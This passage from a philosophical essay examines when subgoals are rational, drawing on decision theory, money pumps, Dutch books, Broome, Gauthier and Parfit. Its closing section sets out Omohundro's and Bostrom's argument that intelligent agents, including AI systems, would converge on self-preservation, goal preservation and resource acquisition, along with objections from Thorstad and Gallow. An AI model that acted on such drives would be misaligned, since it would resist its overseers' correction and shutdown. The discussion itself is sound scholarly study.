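Some Bayesians add further conditions. One condition in the textbook is that if you know the objective probability of something, your credence should match it. A person who knows that a coin is fair but is 90 per cent confident of heads breaks this rule, although her credences may be coherent. Comesaña goes much further. According to Marushak, he thinks there is one rational set of starting credences, which everyone should conditionalise on their evidence. Facts about which evidence supports which hypotheses constrain these credences. For example, observing many green emeralds supports the hypothesis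 that all emeralds are green, so a person should have a high credence in that hypothesis conditional on those observations.

We can criticise the smoker without assuming that every body of evidence supports exactly one credence in every hypothesis, which is hard to believe. His evidence may support credences of 0.5 and 0.7, or 0.4 and 0.75, or nothing very precise, and still clearly indicate that smoking is the worse option for his health.

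Elliott argues that part of what makes something a credence is how it responds to perception and reasoning, which we would miss if we described credences only by their effects on preferences. Although he is interested in what credences are and not in whether they are rational, his argument gives us a good reason to reject something a subjective Bayesian might say, that credences are only numbers we use to represent a person's choices and can't be wrong in any other way.

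But even if credences have to fit the evidence, it follows only that the smoker's credences are irrational. A Bayesian who accepts this requirement could still agree with Parfit that smoking is rational for the smoker, given his credences.

### When the preferences go round in a circle

The smoker's inputs are bad but coherent, and they give a definite answer, whereas incoherent inputs may not. Suppose a man wants some exercise and can swim, cycle or run. He prefers swimming to cycling, cycling to running, and running to swimming. He can choose between any two of these, but when all three are available he has no best choice, because whichever he picks, he prefers one of the others.

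We also can't give the three options utilities that match his preferences. Swimming would need a higher utility than cycling, cycling a higher one than running, and running a higher one than swimming, so swimming's utility would have to be higher than itself. Elliott allows that utilities that hold only in a particular context might still make sense, but the man would need utilities that hold across all three options to calculate which is best.

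There is also a well-known argument, which philosophers call the money pump, that such a man would pay money and get nothing in return. Suppose he has a ticket for a running session. He pays a penny to swap it for a cycling ticket, another penny to swap that for a swimming ticket, and a third to swap that for the running ticket he started with. He is now threepence poorer, and the swaps can start again.

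As *Why MEU?* points out, this version doesn't work if he can see what is coming. He knows that if he holds the swimming ticket, he will pay to swap it for running. So when someone offers him swimming in exchange for his cycling ticket, he is choosing between keeping cycling and paying two more pennies to end up with running. He prefers cycling, so he keeps that ticket. He has paid one penny for something he preferred to what he had, which is no loss from his point of view.

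A different series of offers does work:

1. He can pay a penny and get the swimming ticket at once, or refuse and go on.
2. If he refuses, he can take the cycling ticket for nothing or go on again.
3. If he goes on, he can take either swimming or running for nothing.

At the third step he would choose running, so at the second he is in effect choosing between cycling and running, and he would take cycling. At the first step, then, he is choosing between swimming for a penny and cycling for nothing. If a penny matters little enough to him, he pays. But he could have had swimming for nothing by refusing twice and then choosing it. He knows this throughout, yet his preferences lead him to a worse result than one he could have had for certain.

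He loses only a penny, and perhaps nobody will ever make him these offers. The loss matters because he ends up with less of something he wants, for nothing, without any mistake about the facts. The smoker may do himself far more harm, but what goes wrong for him depends on what smoking does.

### A small Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. It can show that someone's credences are incoherent. Pacuit (2011), in *Rationality*, explains how to get from a credence to a price. If a bet pays *a* euros if *X* is true and *b* euros otherwise, and the agent's credence in *X* is Cr(*X*), the fair price *f* is:

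*f* = Cr(*X*) × *a* + (1 − Cr(*X*)) × *b*

The fair price of a bet that pays 100 euros or nothing is 100 euros times the credence that it will pay. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 that he will be healthy at seventy and 0.4 that he won't. He thinks 80 euros is a fair price for a bet that pays 100 if he is healthy, and 40 for a bet that pays 100 if he isn't. If he buys both, he spends 120 euros and gets back 100 whatever happens.

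Pacuit notes that this argument assumes the agent wants only money, values an extra euro the same however rich he is, and doesn't mind risk. The argument also assumes that he should maximise expected utility, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that. A cautious person can also avoid the loss by not betting.

But incoherent credences cause trouble even for someone who never bets. Suppose that, on the supposition that he smokes, a man has a credence of 0.5 that he will be healthy and 0.7 that he will be ill. On the supposition that he doesn't, his credences are 0.6 and 0.4. If health is worth 100 and illness 0, smoking scores 50 and not smoking 60. Now add 100 to both utilities, which should make no difference because the zero point is arbitrary:

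- smoking: 0.5 × 200 + 0.7 × 100 = 170
- not smoking: 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 100 = 160

Smoking now ranks higher, although his credences and the strength of his desires haven't changed. So they don't determine which subgoal is better. We seemed to get an answer only because we had picked a particular zero.

No bookmaker can lock the original smoker into a certain loss this way, because his credences are coherent. But coherence doesn't protect him from foolish bets. If he takes up smoking, someone who has read the medical evidence could sell him a bet for 80 euros that pays 100 if he stays healthy. On the evidence, the bet is worth only 50, so the seller can expect to make a profit, though the smoker will gain 20 euros if he does stay healthy.

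As with instrumental incoherence, the inconsistency doesn't determine which belief or preference to change. The man who is 0.8 confident that he will be healthy at seventy and 0.4 confident that he won't be could lower either number, and the man who wants exercise could reverse any one of his three preferences.

### Broome's argument against moderate Humeans

John Broome argues in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) that a follower of Hume can't accept the coherence axioms and still refuse to criticise anybody's goals. He uses "Humean" for someone who thinks that no preference is irrational on its own. An extreme Humean stops there, while a moderate Humean also thinks that some *combinations* of preferences are irrational. One example is preferring B to A as a means when you prefer what A will bring about to what B will bring about, and have no preference between A and B in themselves. Other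 examples are violations of transitivity and the rest of the axioms.

Broome tests this position on a man called Maurice. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discusses the case in detail. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than mountaineering. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. He seems to have the same problem as the man who wanted exercise.

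Maurice says that he doesn't. If he turns down a mountaineering trip to stay at home, he will look like a coward, but he won't if he turns down Rome. He is therefore ranking four outcomes, from best to worst: staying at home when he could have gone to Rome, going to Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. This ranking contains no cycle.

This kind of redescription is often reasonable. Mamou repeats Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest. She takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but she takes the small apple over the big one when it would be rude to leave her host the small one. Nothing is wrong with her choices, and we would misunderstand them if we ignored her manners.

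Redescribing outcomes can also show that people who seem to violate Independence do not. *Why MEU?* gives a version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. An urn holds 80 red balls, 19 green ones and 1 blue one. You choose between a gamble that pays £1,000 if the ball drawn is green or blue and one that pays £1,200 if it is green. Many people take the second gamble. Now suppose both gambles also pay £1,000 if the ball is red. The first gamble now guarantees £1,000, and many people switch to it. By Independence they shouldn't, because both gambles pay the same if the ball is red. But someone who gives up a certain £1,000 and draws the blue ball will be especially frustrated. If we count that frustration as part of the outcome, her preferences may fit the theory.

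But anybody can do this. The man who wants exercise could say that swimming when he might have cycled is a different outcome from swimming when he might have run. If we always distinguish outcomes by what the alternative was, each outcome appears in only one choice between two options. Transitivity applies only when the same outcome appears in more than one comparison, so no one's choices would ever violate it. Broome calls this the emptiness problem.

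Broome considers two solutions. The first counts outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets us distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but requires a person to be indifferent between them unless the difference justifies a preference. Either way, some preferences are irrational whatever else the person prefers, such as one between two kinds of swimming that don't differ in any way worth caring about. A moderate Humean can't accept this. Broome concludes, in a passage that Mamou quotes, "She must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean."

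The Tuesday man, a good test of these solutions, prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday, and mild pain on Wednesday to agony on Thursday. If the day of the week can't justify a preference, then on Broome's first solution Tuesday's agony and Thursday's agony are the same outcome. The man therefore prefers agony to mild pain and mild pain to agony, which is incoherent. But this argument against him depends on the judgement that the day doesn't matter, and someone who already accepts that judgement can fault his preferences without an argument about coherence.

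### Can a Humean answer?

James Dreier, whose *Rational preference* (1996) treats decision theory as a large part of any Humean account of practical rationality, tries to save the moderate position. As Mamou reports the reply, Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares about what he is turning down. Maurice can imagine a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, where staying at home means turning down only Rome. He could never face this choice in practice, because if mountaineering is on offer, staying at home means turning that down too. But if he would prefer to stay at home in the imaginary case, his story about cowardice makes sense of his preferences. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed and didn't care about the difference, he is irrational.

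Mamou objects that the test picks out the wrong people. Suppose Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for a different reason. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home. She loves cities, so she prefers Rome to the mountains. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. For her, Rome changes with the alternative and home doesn't, so she fails Dreier's test even though her preferences make sense. Someone else might pass the test because of a preference that has nothing to do with their apparent cycle.

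Dreier could allow for this by asking about all the imaginary comparisons, not just one. Mamou thinks this would be too much to expect of an agent before she settles on a description of her choice. This objection seems too strict, since people can have preferences they have never thought about. Mauricette, for example, can be homesick in Rome without first comparing impossible holidays.

Mamou's own defence of the moderate Humean is that decision theory takes the description of a choice for granted. Anyone who applies the theory assumes that the description includes everything the agent cares about. If it leaves out Maurice's fear of looking like a coward, they are assessing a different man with a different problem. Maurice can't claim that the three-outcome and four-outcome descriptions are both complete. But Mamou thinks that determining which one is complete, as Broome wants decision theory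 to do, is outside the theory's scope.

This is true of the theory, but it doesn't help the Humean much, who still needs some way to stop people from choosing whatever description makes them coherent. Mamou admits that an argument against Humeans might succeed at this earlier stage. If what the agent actually cares about settles the description, we return to something like Dreier's reply.

An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which Mamou also discusses, suggests that Dreier's reply does have some force. They asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Most people preferred a programme that would save 200 for certain to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when the choice was between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, most preferred the gamble. The two certain options are the same, and so are the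 two gambles. Someone could defend these preferences by saying she cares whether a programme's description mentions survivors or deaths. Most people would presumably deny caring about that, which would make their preferences inconsistent by their own standards. A Humean can say so without claiming that it would be irrational to care about the wording.

Broome can still insist that no pattern of choices is irrational in itself, because someone's concerns could always make sense of it. A moderate Humean can agree, but say that a person is irrational if they make those choices without having such concerns. On this view the axioms do constrain people, although we can't apply them without knowing what people care about. But she then has no grounds to criticize someone who really has the strange concern, as the Tuesday man does.

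## Can sound goals and beliefs still produce an irrational subgoal?

An agent with worthwhile goals and well-supported beliefs can still derive an irrational subgoal through a simple slip, as when a woman who knows she needs the 8.10 train sets out to catch the 8.40. Other faults are harder to spot because each step of the derivation looks right on its own.

### The baker who runs out of flour

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Ryan Millsap's example of a baker, Kenny, who has reason to bake a loaf of bread and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. Baking a loaf is a necessary means to completing the display, and baking a giant loaf that takes all his flour is one means of baking a loaf. But if he bakes the giant loaf, he can't bake the cake.

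A means to a means can therefore defeat the original end. If a transmission principle passed Kenny's reason from the display to the loaf, and then from the loaf to the giant loaf, he would have a reason to ruin the display.

Kenny may just be unlucky if he doesn't know how much flour a giant loaf takes. But suppose he knows and isn't thinking about the cake when he picks up the largest tin. His goal is fine and his beliefs are true, but his subgoal is irrational because he knows it will stop him from doing something else he intends to do. He should have checked whether a giant loaf fit his plan for the whole display, not only his plan to bake a loaf.

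Millsap also showed that carelessly repeating the step from ends to means can justify anything. To bake a cake, Kenny must do at least one of two things: bake a cake or burn down the bakery. Burning down the bakery is enough for doing at least one of them. So if reasons pass to necessary means and then to sufficient means, his reason to bake a cake gives him a reason to burn down the bakery. Doing at least one of two things may not really be a means to baking a cake, but this objection doesn't help with the first example, because the giant loaf is an ordinary means to having a loaf.

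In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang describes a partial safeguard in his artificial reasoning system, NARS. Before pursuing a newly derived goal, the system adjusts a score for how desirable the outcome is, given all the goals it has considered so far. It pursues only outcomes with high scores. A baker who worked like this would probably leave the largest tin on the shelf. But he could still make the mistake if he hadn't yet considered the cake, and Wang accepts that his system will sometimes detect unexpected consequences after it has acted.

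### Combining good plans

A similar mistake can happen when an agent combines plans that are each sensible. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, imagine a rat in two situations. In one, it wants a big yellow cheese and a small blue one. In the other, it wants the big cheese and a small pink one. Each goal has a best route. If the rat wants all three cheeses and averages the two routes, it might walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones.

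Abel and Ho write π\* for the best behaviour for a goal and ⊕ for combination. If A and B are the rat's two original goals, then:

π\*(A) ⊕ π\*(B) ≠ π\*(A ⊕ B)

The left side combines two behaviours that are each best for a separate goal, while the right side is the best behaviour for the combined goal. The proposed remedy is to combine the goals first and then work out what to do. For example, someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury should plan to run it without getting injured, perhaps by lengthening her practice runs gradually, rather than compromise between a hard training plan and a week of rest.

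This is good advice, although the rat shows only that combining rational behaviours *can* produce irrational behaviour. A person with one good plan for the morning and another for the afternoon can often do both. It may also be unclear how to combine the goals. If the rat can't get all three cheeses, we need to know whether two are better than one, and the goal "get all three" doesn't specify this. Abel and Ho say they haven't fully resolved the tension between goals as things we can combine and goals as guides to rational behaviour.

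They do suggest a useful distinction between a goal's form and its meaning, like the one linguists draw for sentences. In the version they discuss most, a goal's meaning is how it ranks possible courses of action. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" then mean roughly the same thing, but the second may be easier to plan with, because it is easier to think of a dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. We can use this idea to test a subgoal by asking whether pursuing it would change which course of action is best.

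Some reasonable subgoals fail that test. Suppose a runner wants to finish the marathon in under four hours. To stay motivated, she sets the subgoal of beating the previous day's time, and she earns a point for every minute she improves but loses nothing when she gets slower. If her times on a practice route are 60, 55, 60 and 55 minutes, she scores 5 + 0 + 5 = 10 points, although she is only five minutes faster than when she started. She can keep earning points forever by alternating slow and fast days.

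The solution is to subtract a point for every minute she loses. She then scores 5 − 5 + 5 = 5, which is her overall improvement. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues that generalises this. If we give every state a number and reward each move by the change in that number, then (ignoring any discounting of later rewards) leaving a state and returning to it earns nothing overall, and adding these rewards doesn't change the best behaviour. If the extra rewards don't have this form, the best behaviour may change. The runner was right that improving on yesterday's time would help her, but she turned this into a subgoal that she could satisfy without getting any closer to four hours.

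### Ten steps at 95 per cent

Uncertainty can also accumulate over a long derivation. Suppose the woman who wants to save her library has a plan with ten steps. She needs enough signatures, then a sympathetic councillor, then a place on the agenda, and so on. If each step is 95 per cent likely to work and the steps are independent, the probability that they all work is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599

She could reasonably believe of each step that it will work. But if she takes each one for granted as she plans the next, she may end up almost certain of a plan that has only a 60 per cent chance of working. With fourteen such steps, the plan would be more likely to fail than to succeed. Her problem is easier to miss than Professor Procrastinate's, because each of her ten steps is likely to work, while he faced one that was very unlikely to.

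The assumption of independence matters because she can't work out the plan's probability from the probabilities of its steps without knowing how they are related. If the same sympathetic councillor can arrange everything, the steps may all succeed or all fail together, and the plan could be 95 per cent likely to work. If they tend to fail on different occasions, the probability could be as low as 50 per cent. Still, shorter plans have an advantage. If three independent steps are each 90 per cent likely to work, the chance that all of them work is 73 per cent, which is higher than for ten independent steps at 95 per cent each.

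A plan with a 60 per cent chance of success can be well worth trying. But suppose saving the library is worth 100 to her and the campaign costs 70. If she must pay it all in advance, she should expect to lose about 10, since 0.6 × 100 − 70 = −10. If she takes every step for granted, she will expect to gain 30. Her subgoal of starting the campaign is then a mistake, even though she values the library sensibly and has good evidence about every step.

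But suppose she pays 7 before each step, finds out immediately whether it has worked, and stops if it hasn't. She will then pay for about eight steps on average, so her expected cost falls to about 56 and she should expect to gain nearly 4. The same plan is now worth starting, provided she will in fact stop when a step fails.

### When the reason has gone

People don't always give up a subgoal when the reason for it is gone. In the original story, a friend told the woman that the council had cancelled its meeting, but she still felt she must catch the train. Hume thought a derived desire vanishes once we see it rests on a mistake. Some computer scientists have tried to specify an agent that works roughly this way.

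Khan and Lespérance, in *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change*, describe an agent who keeps a list of goals in order of priority. At every moment she pursues the highest-priority goals that are consistent with one another and with what she knows. Suppose she wants to be rich, adopts the subgoal of working hard, and then adopts the further subgoal of being energetic so that she can work hard. Her list will contain these entries:

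- be rich
- be rich and work hard
- be rich, work hard and be energetic

A subgoal never appears without the goal it serves. When the agent drops a goal, she removes every entry that implies it. If she gives up being rich, she removes all three entries. If she gives up working hard, she removes the last two but still wants to be rich. If she goes bankrupt and can never be rich, all three become inactive, because an entry that includes something impossible is impossible.

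Khan and Lespérance describe this agent as idealised. She reviews all her goals whenever anything changes, whereas intentions in Bratman's theory of planning are more persistent, because people have limited time to reconsider them. She also acts on knowledge, so the model doesn't cover the credulous smoker. Each subgoal can have only one parent goal, a restriction that Khan and Lespérance hope to relax. The restriction matters because being energetic might also make her happy, and then she would be foolish to give up that subgoal merely because she no longer wanted to be rich.

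Wang's system processes a derived goal independently of its parent, so the derived goal can continue after the parent is gone, and can even prevent the parent from being achieved. Wang calls this "goal alienation" and compares it with what the psychologist Gordon Allport called "functional autonomy" in 1937. He argues that a system with limited resources can't always keep track of where its goals came from, and that a subgoal may still serve other goals or the original goal may return.

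Wang also thinks that much of what we admire in people comes from goal alienation. People now play games and enjoy music for fun, whatever purposes these activities once had. But someone who took up running for her health and now loves it has a new base goal, so she no longer needs the old reason. The woman who still feels she must catch the train doesn't want to catch it for its own sake, and her only reason for catching it is a meeting that she knows isn't happening. Her subgoal has lost its original reason without gaining another, so it is irrational in a way that the runner's love of running isn't.

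### Why people stick to their goals

*The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) reviews evidence that people persist with goals simply because they have chosen them. The familiar sunk-cost effect, in which people carry on because they have already spent time or money, can't fully explain this. In one experiment by Chu and Schulz, adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later. When they learned the costs only after choosing, they tended to stick with their choice, although they hadn't yet invested anything in it.

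Holton and her colleagues suggest that this stubbornness has three benefits. A person who decides in the morning to make lasagne saves effort, because she can ignore other recipes for the rest of the day. She can also ask a housemate to pick up the pasta. Finally, her stubbornness protects her from temptation when she walks past a takeaway that evening. There is some evidence for this protection. In one study, reminding people of a goal such as studying made them slower to recognise a word for a temptation, such as "basketball".

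The remaining benefit is motivation. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed that people may start a game for exercise or company, but once they are playing, they want to win. Trying to score is a much clearer guide to what to do next than trying to be healthy and have friends. But they may keep trying to win after the game has stopped serving those original purposes, as when someone plays on with a bad injury.

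These benefits explain why it may be good to be *somewhat* stubborn, but they don't show that the injured player should play on or that the woman should catch her train. The review reports that people pursuing a goal pay less attention to improvements in the alternatives but still notice when their own goal becomes less valuable. A person could therefore ignore the takeaway and still abandon the lasagne if the oven broke. The cancelled meeting makes the woman's own goal less valuable, so there is some reason to expect her to respond to it, and she could do so without losing most of the benefits of sticking to her plans.

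People who can let go of goals also tend to have less stress and better wellbeing, according to a meta-analysis cited in the review. But among people at risk of depression, letting go was associated with more depressive symptoms, possibly because those symptoms make people give up too readily.

### When a good policy demands a bad act

Sometimes an agent can get the benefits of a policy only by being disposed to follow it even when doing so makes the agent worse off. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that it can then be rational to follow the policy. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) adapts a story from Hume about two farmers. My crops will be ready next week and yours a week later, and we would both do better if we helped each other harvest. You will help me only if you expect me to help you in return. But I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, I don't care about you,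 and once you have helped me I will gain nothing by helping you.

Suppose my harvest is worth 5 if I work alone and 10 if you help me, and helping you costs me 3. I get 5 if we work separately, 7 if we help each other, and 10 if you help me and I then leave for Florida. I would like the 10, but I am a poor liar and you are a good judge of sincerity. If I am rational and consider only the future effects of each act, I will have no good reason to help you once you have helped me. Since I know this, I can't sincerely assure you that I will help. You will see that I can't and leave me to harvest alone, so I get 5 instead of the 7 I would have got if we had helped each other.

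Gauthier concludes that I was wrong about my reasons, because I should compare whole courses of action that I can choose. I can choose to give a sincere assurance and keep it, but not to give one and break it, because being sincere involves intending to keep it. I might break it later, but I can't plan to. Helping you is therefore part of the best course of action I can choose, which gives me a reason to do it.

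Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* describes Gauthier's general view as a revision of the theory that we should always do what is best for ourselves. On the revised theory, a disposition is rational if having it can be expected to be best for us, and an act is rational if it results from such a disposition. This reverses the smoker's case, since an act that looks irrational by itself would inherit rationality from the disposition behind it.

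In Parfit's counterexample, we are on a desert island, and you try to make me your slave by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb unless I obey you. We can both see what the other is really like, so bluffing is useless. I can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and I manage to do so. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut, and I know that you will do it if I refuse. If acting on a disposition is rational whenever it was sensible to acquire it, I should refuse, even though I will die.

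Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion, but he later revised his view to require that I still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made my life go better. Parfit then changed the example. Suppose that ignoring threats once saved my life, and that rescuers have just landed on the beach. I gained more from the disposition than I am about to lose, so on the revised view I should still keep the coconut, even though I could hand it over and soon be free. Gauthier could instead require that the disposition be good for me *now*, but then he could no longer say that it is rational to keep a promise once I have received the benefit and could secretly break it.

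| Acting on a disposition is rational if … | Does this support dying for the coconut? | What if the disposition once saved my life? | Does this support keeping a promise I could secretly break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I had good reason to expect it to improve my life when I acquired it | yes | yes | yes |
| I still have reason to believe that acquiring it improved my life | no | yes | yes |
| I have reason to believe that having it now improves my life | no | no | no |

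Gauthier needs a principle that supports keeping the promise but not dying for the coconut, and none of the three does this in every case.

Parfit has another example, based on one by Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill my children unless I open my safe, and I take a drug that makes me temporarily insane so that threats won't work on me. Taking the drug is rational. While I am insane, I burn my manuscripts because I want to preserve them. Gauthier replied that such acts help to convince the robber, but we can suppose that the robber saw me take the drug and is already convinced. Burning the manuscripts then does only harm, but it still results from a useful disposition, so on Gauthier's view it is rational. Parfit points out that even Hume required people to be *trying* to achieve their aims.

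### What can be said for Gauthier

One of Gauthier's arguments is that we do better if we believe it is rational to act on useful dispositions. Parfit replies that a useful belief may be false. If a demon rewarded people for believing that rational acts require a pink bow tie, they would have a good reason to acquire the belief, but that wouldn't make it true. Parfit's reply seems decisive against this argument.

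The argument about the farmers is better because it concerns what I have reason to do, not just what it would be useful to believe. Gauthier finds it surprising that someone could act successfully on all his reasons and still do worse, by the standard that gives him those reasons, than he could have done. Parfit doesn't find this troubling. On the ordinary self-interest theory, I should also become trustworthy if I can, with the one qualification that not every act resulting from trustworthiness is rational. Parfit says that any good theory should accept that irrationality sometimes benefits us, since crazy beliefs can too. Gauthier admits that no account of our reasons can guarantee that someone who acts on them will always do as well as possible.

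Nuclear deterrence makes the disagreement clearer. Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent an attack only by really intending to retaliate, although it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Gauthier once argued that if it is rational to adopt a deterrent policy, one can't consistently call the acts it requires irrational. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, held that if the threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification. David Lewis disagreed, and Parfit supports him. The policy requires only the intention to retaliate, and retaliation will happen only if the policy has failed. Parfit thinks that acts resulting from a useful disposition can be "unwelcome side-effects" of it, like those of a medicine.

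Gauthier's later view handles some of these cases better. According to MacIntosh, he held in *Assure and Threaten* that it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect this to leave your life worse than if you had never formed it. This test allows me to keep my word and help with your harvest, because I end up with 7 rather than the 5 I would have had without giving the assurance. It rules out suicidal retaliation, which would leave a nation's leader worse off than if she had never made the threat. It also normally rules out dying for a coconut, which would leave me worse off than if I had never learned to ignore threats. But it doesn't rule this out if the disposition to ignore threats once saved my life, so Parfit's revised example remains a problem.

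Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, agrees with Parfit that a disposition can be good to have without being good to act on, because its benefits may come from merely having it. He adds that some "well-calibrated" dispositions may pass their rationality on to the resulting acts. A habit of finishing the dinner one has started might do this, since most of its benefits come from actually making dinner. Threat-ignoring is a much less promising candidate because it works by discouraging threats, and by the time I am holding the coconut, it has failed to discourage this threat.

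## When does a subgoal survive the correction of its premises?

A valid inference preserves truth, but its conclusion can be true even when its premises are false. Someone who believes that whales are fish and that all fish live in water can validly conclude that whales live in water. If she then learns that whales are mammals, her argument no longer supports that conclusion, but she would be wrong to infer that whales live on land.

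A subgoal can be robust, meaning that the agent would still derive it if someone corrected the goals or beliefs behind it. Whether it is robust depends on the correction.

### Two mistakes about a train

A traveller wants to catch a train that leaves at 9.20, and the walk to the station takes 30 minutes. She thinks the train leaves at 9.00 and the walk takes 10 minutes, so she sets out at 8.50 and arrives at 9.20, just in time. Both beliefs are wrong by 20 minutes, and the errors cancel out.

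Suppose a friend had corrected one or both of them before she left:

| She believes the train leaves at | She believes the walk takes | She sets out at | She arrives at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.00 | 10 minutes | 8.50 | 9.20 |
| 9.20 | 10 minutes | 9.10 | 9.40 |
| 9.00 | 30 minutes | 8.30 | 9.00 |
| 9.20 | 30 minutes | 8.50 | 9.20 |

If the friend corrects both beliefs, she still sets out at 8.50. If he corrects only her belief about when the train leaves, she misses it, so she is better off with two false beliefs than with one.

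Her plan survives full correction, but only by luck, because nothing about the way she formed her beliefs made it likely that the two errors would be the same size. If she had thought the walk took 5 minutes, she would have set out at 8.55 and missed the train. A subgoal is robust in a more useful sense if it survives a range of corrections, including corrections to one belief at a time.

### Cheap means to valuable ends

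Subgoals are often robust in this more useful sense because the means is cheap and the end is valuable. Suppose that a means costs *c*, that the end is worth *v*, and that the agent will achieve the end with probability *p* if she takes the means and not at all otherwise. Her expected gain from taking the means is *pv* − *c*, which is positive whenever:

*p* > *c*/*v*

If the means requires giving up 5 units of value for an end worth 100, it is worth taking whenever its chance of success is above 0.05. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.9 will expect to gain 85. If her evidence supports a chance of only 0.1, she should expect to gain 5, a seventeenth of her estimate, but she should still take the means. The ten-step campaign to save the library was much less robust. It required giving up 70 units for an end worth 100, so it needed a chance above 0.7 and had only 0.6.

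She can be just as wrong about the value of the end. If the chance really is 0.9, the means is worth 5 as long as the end is worth more than about 5.6.

But a subgoal that survives each correction separately may not survive both together. Suppose the chance is really 0.2 and the end is worth 20. If we correct only the chance, the expected benefit is 0.2 × 100 = 20, and if we correct only the value, it is 0.9 × 20 = 18. Both are above the cost of 5. If we correct both, the expected benefit is 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is below the cost, so she should not adopt the means. The traveller's plan, by contrast, survived both corrections together but neither one alone.

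If the end might come about without the means, *p* has to be the amount by which the means raises the end's chance. The credulous smoker thinks that smoking raises his chance of staying healthy from 0.6 to 0.8, but on his evidence it lowers that chance from 0.7 to 0.5. His subgoal would not survive correction even if cigarettes were free, because he is wrong about the direction of the effect, not just its size.

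The other qualification is that the threshold only compares taking the means with doing nothing. Suppose a second means costs 20 and has a 0.9 chance of success. An agent who believes the first means also has a 0.9 chance will prefer it, because she expects a net gain of 85 from the first and 70 from the second. If she learns that the first means has only a 0.1 chance, it is still better than doing nothing, but she should switch to the second.

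### Good grounds and bad reasons

Suppose a man buys a smoke alarm because his horoscope predicted a fire. He has also read a fire brigade leaflet that gives excellent reasons for having one, but it didn't influence him. He therefore has good reasons to want the alarm, but he wants it only because of the horoscope.

He is in a better position than a traveller who has never seen a timetable or walked to the station. She has no grounds for setting out at 8.50, although it happens to be the right time. If she had a timetable in her bag and walked the route every week, she would have good grounds for leaving then, but she would be ignoring them.

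Suppose the man then realises that horoscopes are worthless. He should still keep the alarm if he has another good reason to have it, and the leaflet gives him one. He has already paid for the alarm, so keeping it costs him only the occasional battery, and a smaller chance of its being useful is enough to justify keeping it than was needed to justify buying it. If he abandoned every subgoal he had derived badly, he would lose some good ones.

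The bad derivation still matters while he believes in horoscopes. If next month's horoscope predicts a year without fires, he may take the alarm down, even though the leaflet is still in the drawer. His neighbour, who bought the same alarm because of the leaflet, won't. The man may also derive bad subgoals from his good one. If the horoscope's prediction is for a fire on a Friday, he might save the battery for Fridays. So even when his corrected premises would support a subgoal, he may abandon it or pursue it badly.

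### Subgoals that suit almost any goal

A subgoal can survive a change of goal as well as a correction of belief. If Scarlet saves up for her saucer of mud and then loses interest in mud, she can spend the money on something else.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a general argument of this kind in 2008. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains, he argued from microeconomic theory that any efficient goal-directed system would have certain subgoals, whatever its main goal. He called them "drives", meaning tendencies, not feelings, according to *Instrumental succession*. Nobody would have to program them in. Being destroyed would stop a system from making progress towards almost any objective, so a rational system will usually have a reason to avoid it.

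The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that attaining certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own mind, better technology and more resources. Even an agent that wanted only to calculate digits of π could use more computers. Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. If he is right about both, we may be able to predict an agent's subgoals without knowing its final goal.

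Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom infers that many agents will pursue certain things from the separate claim that those things would help them. Thorstad says, for example, that he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow similarly notes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't going to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. The means may be valuable, but it falls below the threshold because its chance of success is too low for the time and effort it requires. Likewise, a machine whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as quickly as possible would be irrational to stop and collect resources on the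 way.

One might reply that a superintelligent machine could acquire money or power at very little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs would be low is assuming something about the machine's desires. This is a good answer if we know nothing about those desires. But some costs, such as the chance of failure, also depend on ability, and a more capable agent would presumably fail less often.

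*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that arguments for convergence tend to assume an agent with one overriding goal, whereas in practice agents have to make trade-offs and compromises. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. On one account, a means promotes a goal if it makes success more probable, but the paper doubts that this account or its main rival can support the alarming conclusions.

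### An agent with random desires

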